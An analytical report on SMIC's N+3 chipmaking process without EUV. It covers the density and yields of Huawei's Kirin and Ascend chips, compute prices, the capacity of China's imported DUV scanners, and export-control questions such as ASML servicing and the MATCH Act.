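- The graphics unit is at least 70% faster than the Kirin 9020's in two benchmarks, but the newest rivals are about 2.4 to 3.2 times faster again.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of SMIC's process, because the rival chips have better-designed cores as well as newer TSMC processes. A comparison with the Helio G99 does not isolate it either, because that is a budget chip with different cores. N+3 may therefore be closer to N6 in speed than the phone benchmarks suggest.

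The evidence that N+3 costs more than N6 is also indirect. SMIC quadruple-patterns a metal layer that TSMC double-patterns, and TSMC also saves masks with EUV. SMIC's process must therefore take more steps on the most important layers. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, available to subscribers, reconstructs the exact number of masks.

### Whether N+3 is a 5 nm process

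TechInsights concluded in December 2025 that SMIC's N+3 process was "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* compared N+3 with improved 7 nm processes such as N7.

Measurements from microscope images show that SMIC's gate spacing fell from 63 to 57 nm. Tom's Hardware's earlier article *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* inferred from the wording of a TechInsights summary that SMIC had almost stopped shrinking the transistors themselves, and that the spacing of fins and gates had barely changed. The images are better evidence, and they do not support the article's conclusion about the gates.

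N+3's density is a little under halfway between that of N+2 and that of a true 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's N5 at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, which makes N+3 about 18% less dense than N5 and about 22% denser than N+2. The fairest label for N+3 is probably "6 nm-class".

The lowest wires in SMIC's N+3 process are less than 36 nm apart, which is the spacing in Intel's newest laptop chips, made on its 18A process. The SemiAnalysis headline suggests this more flattering comparison, but the article itself calls the measure cherry-picked. Intel's process can print wires 32 nm apart, but has less need to because Intel freed space on the front of the wafer by moving the power wiring to the back.

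TechInsights' newsletter, *The Chip Insider*, mocked the idea that such results were a shock. It put SMIC four years behind in 2023 and six years behind now. TechInsights has a commercial interest here, because SemiAnalysis presented its own laboratory as a direct competitor. Going by production dates, the lag has grown less than that. It has held steady or grown by about a year, depending on which TSMC process is used for comparison. N+2 reached phones a little over five years after TSMC began volume production of N7, which has about the same density. N+3 arrived about five years after N6, or about six and a half after N7+, which was almost as dense.

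Huawei's own density figures are higher than the teardown's. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines "τ Scaling" vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports that Huawei claimed 155 million transistors per square millimetre before it adopted LogicFolding, its method of stacking logic in two layers, and 238 million after. Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) reports that analysts think such calculations may be inflated.

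### Wafer prices and yields

Nobody outside SMIC and Huawei has published a measured yield for N+2 or N+3. Most of the circulating figures come from a few unnamed people, and news sites have repeated them many times. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) and Wccftech's *SMIC 5nm yields between 60 and 70 percent, claims tipster* relayed the later figures.

| Date | Claim | Origin |
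|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | SMIC charges 40–50% more than TSMC for 7 nm and 5 nm | Financial Times, relayed by Asia Times |
| Early 2024 | 7 nm yield is under a third of TSMC's | Unnamed experts in the same Financial Times report |
| Early 2024 | 7 nm yield is below 50% | Analysts cited by Reuters |
| Early 2024 | Yield could be 50% at 7 nm and 30–40% at 5 nm | Unnamed engineers; a Wccftech writer gave the same 5 nm range |
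| March 2025 | 5 nm wafers cost up to 50% more than TSMC's, with a third of the yield | Unnamed industry sources, from Wccftech through TrendForce |
| Before the Kirin 9030 | 5 nm yield is 60–70% | A social media tipster; another tipster rejected it |
| December 2025 | N+3 should face "significant yield challenges", no figure | TechInsights, after its teardown, quoted by Tom's Hardware |

The last row of the table is an expert judgement based on measured wire spacing. All the other rows are hearsay or outside estimates. The early-2024 figures describe N+2 or a 5 nm process that did not yet exist, so they are not evidence about N+3. The March 2025 claim is the latest to put a number on SMIC's price premium, but it probably adds little because it repeats the previous year's figures and applies the low yield to 5 nm instead of 7 nm.

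The early estimates also disagree with each other. Asia Times puts TSMC's 7 nm yield in 2019 at 93.5%. A third of that is 31%, well below the engineers' 50%. If SMIC charged 40–50% more per wafer and each wafer produced only a third as many working chips, each working chip would cost Huawei more than four times what TSMC's customers pay.

The range is even wider in defect density. For a chip the size of the Kirin 9030, the simple yield formula gives about 0.84 fatal flaws per square centimetre at a 31% yield and about 0.25 at 70%. A phone maker with state support could tolerate either yield. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights accepts that N+3 makes a production-quality phone chip but expects low yields on large AI dies.

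Huawei's product range is rough evidence that SMIC's phone-chip yields are tolerable. In the Mate 90 series, launched in October 2026, the standard model runs on the Kirin 9030, while the Pro Max has a newer stacked chip (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). Huawei would be unlikely to put last year's flagship processor in this year's entry model if SMIC could make only a few. But subsidies could produce the same result, and according to heise online, N+3 is probably possible only with subsidies.

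### What SMIC's accounts can and cannot confirm

SMIC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, has risen while it has been making these chips. It was 21% in 2025, up three points on the year before, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last year*. In the third quarter of 2026 it reached 29.9%, up from 22.0% a year earlier, according to *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (ifeng). SMIC's factories ran at 97.3% of capacity that quarter, and the company expected its margin to fall to 26–28% in the fourth quarter.

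SMIC's rising margin is only weak evidence against very low yields, partly because a contract chipmaker normally sells wafers, so the customer absorbs most of the loss when chips fail. Low yields on the Kirin would therefore reduce Huawei's profits more than SMIC's.

The margin also covers the whole company, and most of SMIC's business is in older processes. The average price that quarter was about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer, which has less than half the area of the 300 mm wafers used in advanced factories. All phone chips brought in 14.3% of wafer revenue, or roughly $440 million, down from 21.5%, or about $490 million, a year earlier. Those totals include cheap chips for every phone maker, so they are upper limits on SMIC's revenue from Huawei's phone processors.

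The recent growth came largely from elsewhere. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited stronger orders for chips that support AI systems, such as controllers, specialised memory and chips made with BCD, a process common in power management. The business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai) also reports, in *中芯国际赵海军：三季度平均晶圆单价环比提升1.8%* (2026), that Zhao said the average wafer price rose 1.8% over the quarter. That average covers all products, so we can't tell from it what Huawei pays for N+3. Luke James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) reports that SMIC had already raised prices over the summer and told customers to expect "fairer pricing".

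SMIC's accounts rule out some extreme prices. Suppose all of its phone revenue came from Kirin wafers. If SMIC sold them at cost, the rest of the business would need a margin of 35% to produce the reported total, which is possible. If it sold them for half their cost, the rest would need a margin of about 52%, which is hard to believe for a company that makes mostly older chips. Huawei therefore probably pays at least close to full cost, with or without government help. The accounts fit a price premium of 40–50%, but they fit 20% or 100% about as well.

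### What SMIC can still do without EUV

Ahmad and Wagner also project two further generations, which they call N+4 and N+5. SMIC has announced neither. The projections scale N+3's density by the area of a smaller cell, which would be difficult to make. N+4 would have cells 198 nm tall and gates 54 nm apart, giving 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's N5. N+5, at 170 nm and 53 nm, would reach 163.6 million.

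The main way to shorten the cell for N+4 is to run four wires instead of five through it in the lowest metal layer. That leaves less room for connections inside the cell. The two kinds of transistor in each cell would also have to sit closer together, as Intel and TSMC managed in later generations that used EUV.

A shorter cell also requires the wires above it to be closer together. In N+3, the wires in the third metal layer are 40 nm apart, so 5.7 of them fit in the height of a cell. Fitting the same number into a 198 nm cell requires a spacing of about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning, so this layer needs quadruple patterning (SAQP).

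The second metal layer also needs SAQP. SMIC fits three of its wires for every two gates, so gates 54 nm apart mean wires 36 nm apart. Fitting one wire per gate would relax the spacing to 54 nm, but designers would have fewer ways to connect the cell.

N+4 could therefore need SAQP on three metal layers, up from one in N+3. Intel struggled with two, although SMIC has already put one such layer into production. Each additional SAQP layer also requires more cut masks.

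A patent application that SMIC filed in October 2024 gives an idea of how many exposures are involved. In *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, chentfred counts up to five masks for a single layer with wires 24 nm apart: one for the starting pattern and as many as four for cuts and blocked areas. The application covers a way to mix SAQP with ordinary double patterning on one layer without adding masks. An immersion scanner could in principle reach 19 nm with SAQP, so resolution alone will not stop SMIC soon. However, the application is evidence of what SMIC is researching and only weak evidence of what it can make in volume.

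Alignment may be the tighter limit. According to heise online, the scanner approved for sale to China aligns patterns to within 1.6 nm, compared with less than 1 nm for ASML's latest immersion model. These errors can combine when a layer uses five masks.

N+5 would rely less on finer printing. Chips normally run power and signals through the same wires on the front of the wafer. In the projection, SMIC would move the power wiring and some of the transistor contacts to the back, freeing space on the front. The cell could then shrink again even as the pitch of the lowest wires widened slightly, to about 34 nm. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, line up patterns on the back with transistors on the front, and build a second set of metal layers. Each of these steps can ruin a wafer that has already been through hundreds of others. Even with these changes, N+5 would have less than three-quarters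 of N3P's density.

The move from N+2 to N+3 took a little over two years, and Ahmad and Wagner expect N+4 to take longer. If they are right, SMIC would not ship a chip as dense as TSMC's N5 until 2028 at the earliest, about eight years after TSMC did. SMIC's lag would be growing even as its chips improved.

Whether SMIC takes these steps depends partly on who pays. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, reports that experts doubt further progress with older scanners would be economically viable. That would stop a company that had to compete with TSMC on price, but SMIC has a customer that cannot buy from TSMC and a government willing to subsidise it. Money is less help in getting more scanner time, and a denser process could leave SMIC with fewer finished wafers.

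## Huawei's Ascend processors: yield and cost when the chip is large

Huawei gets both its phone processors and its AI processors from SMIC's best production lines. Each Ascend chip in its data centres contains two dies, each three to five times the size of a Kirin phone chip, so the same number of defects per wafer ruins a much larger share of Ascend dies than of Kirin chips.

### The same flaws on a larger die

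Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, which is 137 mm². It assumes that 70% of these dies work. Turning the simple yield formula around gives the defect density:

defect density = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 fatal flaws per cm²

At a density of 0.26 defects per cm², a 400 mm² die yields exp(−4 × 0.26), or 35%. A 665 mm² die yields 18%, and an 800 mm² die yields 12%.

The number of whole dies on a 300 mm wafer follows from another standard approximation, with the die area A in mm²:

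dies per wafer = 70,686 ÷ A − 942 ÷ √(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area. The second subtracts the partial dies around the edge, where 942 is the wafer's circumference in mm. For a 400 mm² die, this gives 176.7 minus 33.3, or about 143.

According to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, the industry-standard yield for chips like Huawei's 910C is 60%. If a mature process achieves that yield on the 910C's 665 mm² dies, its defect density is 0.077 per cm², less than a third of the figure above.

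| Die area | Whole dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.26 | Two-die chips at 0.26 | Good dies at 0.077 | Two-die chips at 0.077 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 459 | 321 | – | 413 | – |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 143 | 50 | 25 | 105 | 52 |
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910B, 910C) | 80 | 14 | 7 | 48 | 24 |
| 800 mm² | 65 | 8 | 4 | 35 | 17 |

The mature process makes only 29% more phone chips from each wafer, but more than three times as many 910Cs. These counts leave out packaging losses. If 80% of packages survive assembly, only 20 of the 25 Ascend 950s are usable.

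The result depends heavily on the assumption that 70% of Kirin dies work. If only half do, the defect density is about 0.5 per cm², and yield is 13% for a 400 mm² die and 3% for a 665 mm² die. SMIC would then get one or two 910Cs per wafer.

Low yield also explains why SMIC has preferred to make phone chips. A wafer that produces seven 910Cs could have produced 321 Kirin phone chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, found that SMIC gave Ascend dies a fairly low share of its capacity because smaller mobile processors were better business.

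### Selling dies that partly work

The table counts a die as good only if it has no fatal defect, so it excludes dies that Huawei can sell with a damaged core switched off.

The die in the 910B and 910C appears to have 25 AI cores. At 0.26 flaws per square centimetre, an average die has 1.73 flaws. If the cores cover 60% of the die's area, 1.04 of those flaws fall on cores and 0.69 elsewhere. A flaw elsewhere, for example in the circuits that connect the cores, still ruins the die. The chance of having no flaws there is exp(−0.69), or 50%, which is the highest yield that disabling faulty cores can achieve.

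All 25 cores work on about 35% of dies, which gives the original yield of 18%. If Huawei accepts one dead core, the yield rises to 36%. If it accepts two, the yield rises to 46%, and the wafer provides 37 usable dies instead of 14, each with at least 92% of its cores working. Accepting two dead cores on the mature process gives a yield of 81%, so that process's advantage shrinks from 3.4 times to about 1.8 times.

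The 60% share is a guess, but at any plausible value Huawei can recover much of the loss by selling slightly slower chips. A reported yield means little unless the source says which dies it counts as working.

### From TSMC's dies to SMIC's

TSMC made the first Ascend 910 on its N7+ process, which uses EUV for a few layers. The compute die measured 456 mm², according to a copy of a Tom's Hardware article on ahanova.pages.dev. After TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, Huawei turned to SMIC for the 910B, whose die is 46% larger. Tom's Hardware thinks SMIC used its N+1 process for this die, and that lower transistor density is the more likely reason it is larger.

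The 910C puts two 910B dies in one package. TrendForce describes a simpler design than Nvidia's, with two silicon interposers joined by an organic base. It reports that the chip performs 800 trillion operations per second on sixteen-bit numbers, about 80% of an H100's speed.

TSMC, not SMIC, made many of these dies. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary, Sophgo, in breach of the export controls. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, which fit both the 910B and the 910C. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* describes a teardown that found TSMC silicon in the 910C, which Huawei had presented as its own chip.

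In *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*, Zafar cites industry sources who told CSIS that Huawei might have stockpiled enough dies for a million 910Cs. The headline's figure of about 750,000 would fit a loss of about a quarter in assembly.

Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies makes its early Ascend sales poor evidence of what SMIC can make. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and forecast 805,000 for 2025, 653,000 of them 910Cs. Those chips would need about two million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. SMIC made some of the dies, but the stockpile alone could have covered the total. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months, so 2026 is the first year in which Huawei depends mainly on SMIC for its AI chips.

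Each Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² each in the 910C. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies to improve yield. Huawei may also have moved some circuits off the compute dies, because a purported photograph of the package shows what look like separate input/output dies beside them.

The 950 also has less computing power than the 910C, at 0.51 H100-equivalents against 0.81, although the comparison is rough because Epoch AI rates the 910C on sixteen-bit numbers. A wafer of 950s nevertheless provides more computing power than a wafer of 910Cs. At 0.26 flaws per cm², the totals are about 13 and six H100-equivalents, and on the mature process they are 26 and 19. The smaller die therefore roughly doubles output per wafer at the higher flaw rate but adds only about a third on the mature process.

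### What Huawei's yields may have been

All the published yields for Ascend chips come from unnamed sources or bank analysts, and nearly all are for the 910B and 910C. In November 2024 Reuters reported yields of about 20% for the 910C and about 50% for the 910B, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). TrendForce says commercial production usually needs a yield of 70%.

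The two chips use the same die, so 20% and 50% cannot both be die yields. Both could be right if 20% is the yield of finished 910Cs. Two dies picked at random from a process with a 50% yield both work a quarter of the time, and a packaging yield of 80% would bring that down to 20%. But a maker that tests its dies before pairing them avoids most of that loss, so one of the reports may be wrong.

The Financial Times reported that by February 2025 the 910C's yield had reached nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, with a target of 60%. At 40% the production line made a profit for the first time. Tsai and Li report in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year on N+2. Huawei seems to have shipped more than six times as many 910Cs as planned, and dies made by TSMC probably explain much of the difference.

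Banks were less optimistic. Morgan Stanley expected the 910B's yield to be 30% at the end of 2025 and 70% by 2027, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank also estimated that 78 of these dies fit on a wafer, close to the 80 in the table above. The Japanese bank Mizuho also estimated a yield of about 30%, according to Wccftech. Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of roughly 20% yield on the largest dies of Cambricon, a Beijing AI chip designer that also uses N+2.

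For a 665 mm² die, yields of 20%, 30% and 40% imply defect densities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.14 per cm². All three are below the 0.26 implied by Epoch AI's phone example, which would give a yield of about 18% at this die size. SMIC's process may be somewhat better than that example, or the reported yields may include dies with a few dead cores, and counting those would raise the 18% into the reported range. The evidence suggests that SMIC can make large dies with poor yields that are still well above zero.

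SMIC's chips also take longer to make than TSMC's. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes eight months, against about three for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. 3DTested splits the eight months into six in the factory and two for packaging and module assembly. TSMC's three months seem to cover only the factory stage, so it is fairer to compare them with SMIC's six months in the factory.

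A longer cycle ties up twice as many wafers in the factory. It also slows learning, because an engineer who changes an early step may wait months to find out whether more of the finished dies work. It does not reduce steady output, since finished wafers still leave as fast as new ones enter.

### Whether N+3 can make data-centre chips

SMIC makes the Ascend 950 on N+3, its newest process. In March 2026 TechInsights judged that N+3 "will not be a viable solution for data center AI chips". It expected low yields on large dies and thought China might continue out of national pride, without commercial success.

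Three days later Huawei launched the 950PR, the first version of the 950, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*. The company reportedly aimed to make 750,000 of them in 2026. The other version, the 950DT, has faster memory and was due in the fourth quarter. The first data centre to use the 950DT opened in mid-November and cost 1 billion yuan ($150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At the price Huawei quoted in September, that would buy at most 4,000 chips.

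Huawei also said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910Cs and that systems built on the 950 were following, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A 910C supernode normally links 384 chips, so customers had deployed at least 384,000 chips this way, many of which probably contain TSMC dies.

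Much of the disagreement is about die size. TechInsights was right that a die near 800 mm² would yield badly on N+3, and Huawei seems to have agreed, since it cut its dies to half that size. *The $100 Billion Question* (TechInsights, May 2026) considered how smaller dies, advanced packaging and more wafers from SMIC might offset the limits of the process.

TechInsights' doubts about commercial success look weaker. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and by late August it had sold out of the 910C (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). But Chinese buyers have few alternatives, so Huawei's chips could sell well even with very low yields. The 750,000 figure was also a target, and nobody has published an independent count of finished 950s.

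Huawei cannot shrink its dies much further because it also wants faster chips. According to Epoch AI, its next processor, the 960, stays on N+3 and should double the 950's performance, mostly through larger dies or more of them in each package. If the 960 does the same amount of computing per mm² as the 950, it needs about four 400 mm² dies. A wafer with 50 good dies then makes 12 chips instead of 25, so better packaging makes each chip more powerful but leaves the wafer's total compute about the same.

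Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that the training version of the Ascend 960 will arrive three quarters early, and that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand.

### The price of a unit of compute

Prices for these chips rose sharply during 2026, partly because the memory in them became scarce. Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that in September a 950DT card cost more than 250,000 yuan, a 950PR more than 80,000 and a 910C board more than 110,000.

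Epoch AI prices Nvidia's B300 at roughly $40,000 and rates it at 6.75 times the speed of a 950 on four-bit numbers, which makes it about 3.4 H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Price | H100-equivalents | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 3.4 | $12,000 |
| Ascend 910C | $16,400 | 0.81 | $20,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | $11,900 | 0.51 | $24,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 price | $37,300 | 0.51 | $74,000 |
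| Ascend 950DT, Epoch AI's assumed price | $20,000 | 0.51 | $40,000 |

Chinese buyers therefore pay about twice as much per unit of compute for the 910C and 950PR as foreign buyers pay for the B300, and about six times as much for the 950DT. Nvidia designed the B300 for four-bit work, so comparing the chips on eight-bit work would narrow these gaps, but accounting for Huawei's weaker software would widen them.

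The 950DT's price is uncertain. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) relays a report that the AI company DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of them for $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. This might be lower than the Reuters price partly because the order was very large or the quote was earlier. Reuters' sources said the price had risen by 20–50% in two months. Epoch AI found that, at $20,000, the 950DT matched the B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, the measure that matters most for some AI work. At the September price, it offers about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

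Prices do not show how much of the extra expense comes from lithography, but comparing the two versions of the 950 gives some indication. Both use the same compute dies, and the 950PR sells for $11,900. The dies cannot plausibly account for more than that, so at least two-thirds of the 950DT's price must come from memory, assembly and scarcity.

The dies probably cost far less than the upper limit. Huawei paid TSMC about $500 million for 2.9 million dies, or about $170 each. At 48 good dies per wafer, that is $8,300 a wafer. Suppose SMIC charges 50% more, the top of the range in press reports, which makes $12,400. The silicon then costs as follows:

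- **Ascend 950:** about $500 per chip at a defect density of 0.26, or $240 on the mature process.
- **Ascend 910C:** about $1,800 per chip at 0.26, or $520 on the mature process.

By this estimate, poor yield adds about $260 to the cost of a 950 that sells for $11,900. N+3 wafers probably cost more than these older ones, because the process quadruple-patterns more layers, but even a doubled wafer price would raise the added cost to only about $500.

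Morgan Stanley's much higher figures, 50,000 yuan for a 910B and 110,000 for a 910C in 2025, look inconsistent with this. Zafar describes them as Huawei's costs, but they are more likely to be selling prices. A 910C board sold for about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026, and Huawei could hardly profit at that price if the chip cost it 110,000.

### What the state can pay for

A government can easily absorb the direct cost of bad dies. On the estimate above, making a million 950s would waste about $260 million more silicon than on a mature process. Big Fund III, the national chip fund that China set up in May 2024, has $47.5 billion, according to EnkiAI's *SMIC's AI Chip Strategy 2026*, a vendor's page. Similarly, Patel and colleagues wrote that ASML's NXT:1980 machine can probably print chips beyond 7 nm if someone subsidises the low throughput and yield.

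The higher selling prices are a larger burden. A million H100-equivalents cost $8–12 billion more at the prices of the 910C and 950PR than they would in B300s. At the September price of the 950DT, they cost about $62 billion more, which exceeds the whole of Big Fund III. Much of that money stays in China as profit for Huawei and its suppliers, so the country loses less than the buyers do, but the part spent on smuggled foreign memory goes abroad.

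Beijing has also passed some of the cost to its technology companies by pushing them to buy domestic chips, which MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes as "neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones".

Huawei's systems also use more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384, which combines 384 Ascend 910C chips, draws nearly four times as much power as comparable Nvidia equipment, according to Tom's Hardware. If the comparison is with a single Nvidia rack of 72 chips, which does less computing in total, the difference in energy used per calculation is smaller.

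Even the full fourfold power penalty is affordable. If Nvidia's systems need 0.5 kW for each H100-equivalent and Huawei's need 2 kW, the extra 1.5 kW adds up to about 13,000 kWh over a year of continuous use, which costs about $1,050 at 8 cents per kWh. A million H100-equivalents would need an extra 1.5 GW, roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors, at a cost of about $1 billion a year. According to a Wccftech headline, China already subsidises electricity for data centres with domestic chips, cutting some bills by up to half.

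Subsidies are less useful for replacing the lost wafers. At 25 chips per wafer, a million 950s take 40,000 wafers before packaging losses, compared with about 19,000 on the mature process. SMIC has to run the extra 21,000 or so wafers through every patterning step, which uses scanner time that could have gone to other chips.

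## The imported scanners already in China: how many wafers they can print

China imported about 180 DUV scanners between 2021 and 2024, by the AI Futures Project's count. These machines, and others bought before and since, print nearly all of the country's advanced chips. Their number limits how many wafers SMIC can finish while China's home-built scanners are still in testing. The limit is probably well above what Huawei's AI chips need today, but it would fall if ASML had to stop servicing the machines.

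### Who owns the scanners and who can still buy them

Most of the 180 are probably immersion scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* estimates that ASML ships about 130 immersion systems in a typical year, or 520 over four years, and has almost 99% of the market. If all 180 were immersion scanners, China would have bought 35% of those 520. That share is plausible because China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

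A Chinese factory may still buy the NXT:1980Di if it doesn't make advanced chips, so a company can have some sites that qualify and others that don't. Patel and colleagues note that the rules allow NXT:1980 machines at certain SMIC sites.

Chinese firms also had time to stock up on newer models before the Dutch licence rules took effect. According to Patel and colleagues, Japan and the Netherlands often adopt American controls about six months late or not at all, and Chinese firms use the delay to rush-order years' worth of equipment.

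The scanners' owners include SMIC, Hua Hong (China's second-largest contract chipmaker), factories linked to Huawei, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. No public source reports how many scanners each owner has.

### How many wafers each scanner can finish

The number of immersion scanners a factory needs is:

scanners needed = wafer starts × immersion exposures per wafer ÷ wafers a scanner prints per month

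SMIC does not publish its exposure counts. The closest substitute is ASML's 2016 figure of 54 exposures for a 7 nm chip made without EUV, which may be somewhat high.

At AnandTech's figure of 300 wafers an hour, an immersion scanner running nonstop could print 216,000 in a 30-day month. But scanners stop for maintenance and calibration, or to wait for wafers. At an assumed 60% of its rated output, a scanner would print about 130,000 wafers a month, counting a wafer again each time it returns for another exposure.

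At 54 exposures per wafer, each immersion scanner can finish about 2,400 wafers a month. ASML estimates that a factory with EUV would need only 19 immersion exposures per wafer, so each immersion scanner could help finish about 6,800. Lacking EUV therefore reduces the number of wafers China can finish per immersion scanner by almost two-thirds.

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could start 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these estimates conservative. The table shows how many scanners each level would need.

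| Wafer starts per month | 54 exposures (generic 7 nm) | 60 exposures (guess for N+3) | 76–91 exposures (5 nm-class without EUV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 8 | 9 | 12–14 |
| 45,000 | 19 | 21 | 26–32 |
| 60,000 | 25 | 28 | 35–42 |
| 80,000 | 33 | 37 | 47–56 |

The figure of 60 for N+3 is a guess. Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 quadruple-patterns its lowest metal layer, which N+2 only double-patterned. Tighter wires also need more cuts, so a handful of extra exposures seems reasonable. The last column adds 22 to 37 exposures to the 7 nm figure, which is the gap between Scotten Jones's estimate of 78 masks for TSMC's N7 and the 100 to 115 that a 5 nm process might need without EUV.

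A denser process would therefore give SMIC little or no extra computing power from a fixed number of scanners. Moving from N+3 to the projected N+4 would fit about 22% more transistors into the same area. But raising the exposures per wafer from 60 to between 76 and 91 would cut the number of wafers by 21% to 34%, so the scanners would print 4% to 20% fewer transistors in total, before counting any loss of yield.

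### What memory and older chips leave over

At their estimated 2026 capacity, SMIC's advanced lines need about 28 scanners, a small part of the national fleet. Many of the rest are used to make memory chips. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to reach 300,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. If each of those wafers takes 20 immersion exposures, CXMT needs about 46 scanners. If other factories also print 200,000 wafers a month of older logic chips, with 10 immersion exposures per wafer, they need another 15.

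In total, this work needs about 89 of the 180 scanners. The exposure counts for memory and older chips are guesses, as is the volume of older chips. If the scanners ran at half the assumed speed, the same work would occupy the whole fleet. The spare capacity could therefore be between zero and about 90 scanners, plus however many China imported before 2021 and after 2024.

Huawei's AI chips take up little of this capacity. Meeting its 2026 target of 750,000 Ascend 950PRs would take about 37,500 wafers at the earlier estimate of 20 usable chips per wafer. That is about 3,100 wafers a month, or less than the output of two scanners. Even if SMIC's defect density were about twice as high, Huawei's target would take only about four scanners.

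Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC's capacity would stop limiting Ascend production by the end of 2025. They wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That looks like a mistake for "per year". A wafer holds only about 80 of the large 910C dies, so 20,000 wafers would yield at most about 1.6 million a month. At the yields estimated earlier, they would produce 3 million to 12 million good dies a year, still enough for several times Huawei's current sales.

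Patel and colleagues also point out that in trade talks China asked the United States to relax controls on memory but not on lithography tools. This suggests that scanners were not China's most urgent shortage, though its negotiators may have left them out because they expected a refusal.

Scanners could still become the limit if China wanted many times more AI chips. China can't move its scanners freely between uses, because they belong to different companies and some older models may align patterns too poorly for 7 nm-class work. The AI Futures Project argues that until China's own machines are good enough, it can expand its most advanced production only through imports that the Dutch government controls. By the table's figures, SMIC needs eight or nine more scanners for its planned growth from 60,000 to 80,000 wafers a month. China made up about 20% of ASML's system sales in 2026, which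 suggests that it still buys more scanners than that each year.

### Advanced production outside SMIC

Huawei has been building its own factories. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They mention reports that factories they believe to be Huawei's could outproduce SMIC in 2026. If that meant another 60,000 wafers a month of N+3-class chips, those factories would need about 28 scanners of their own.

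That forecast looks premature. SMIC still makes both the Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950. Equipment spending indicates what a factory might eventually produce, since a new line can take years to reach good yields.

According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is also licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. Hua Hong will still have to learn to run them on its own machines, but it won't have to develop them itself. The licensing weakens controls aimed at SMIC alone, since more companies would be able to use imported scanners to make advanced chips.

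### What ASML's engineers do

A scanner needs constant maintenance. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, station full-time staff in chip factories to maintain and calibrate machines and replace worn parts. The Dutch and Japanese governments still allow this in Chinese factories, even for machines the companies could no longer sell there. The United States bars American toolmakers from servicing equipment in China's advanced factories.

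Parts are harder to replace than people. A DUV scanner's light comes from an excimer laser, which wears out. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. ChinaTalk suggests that Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might be able to replace them, and says unauthorised parts are common across the industry. Calibrating a scanner also depends on ASML's control software. Chinese engineers could keep running the versions they have, but they would lose updates and help with faults.

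Most of the people who service imported chipmaking equipment in China would stay there. ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire Chinese engineers locally and use subcontractors, whom the factories could hire directly. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese factories have begun using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running.

### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would stop both the sales and the servicing. It is a response to the gap between American and allied rules, which one sponsor's office says "puts American companies last" (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

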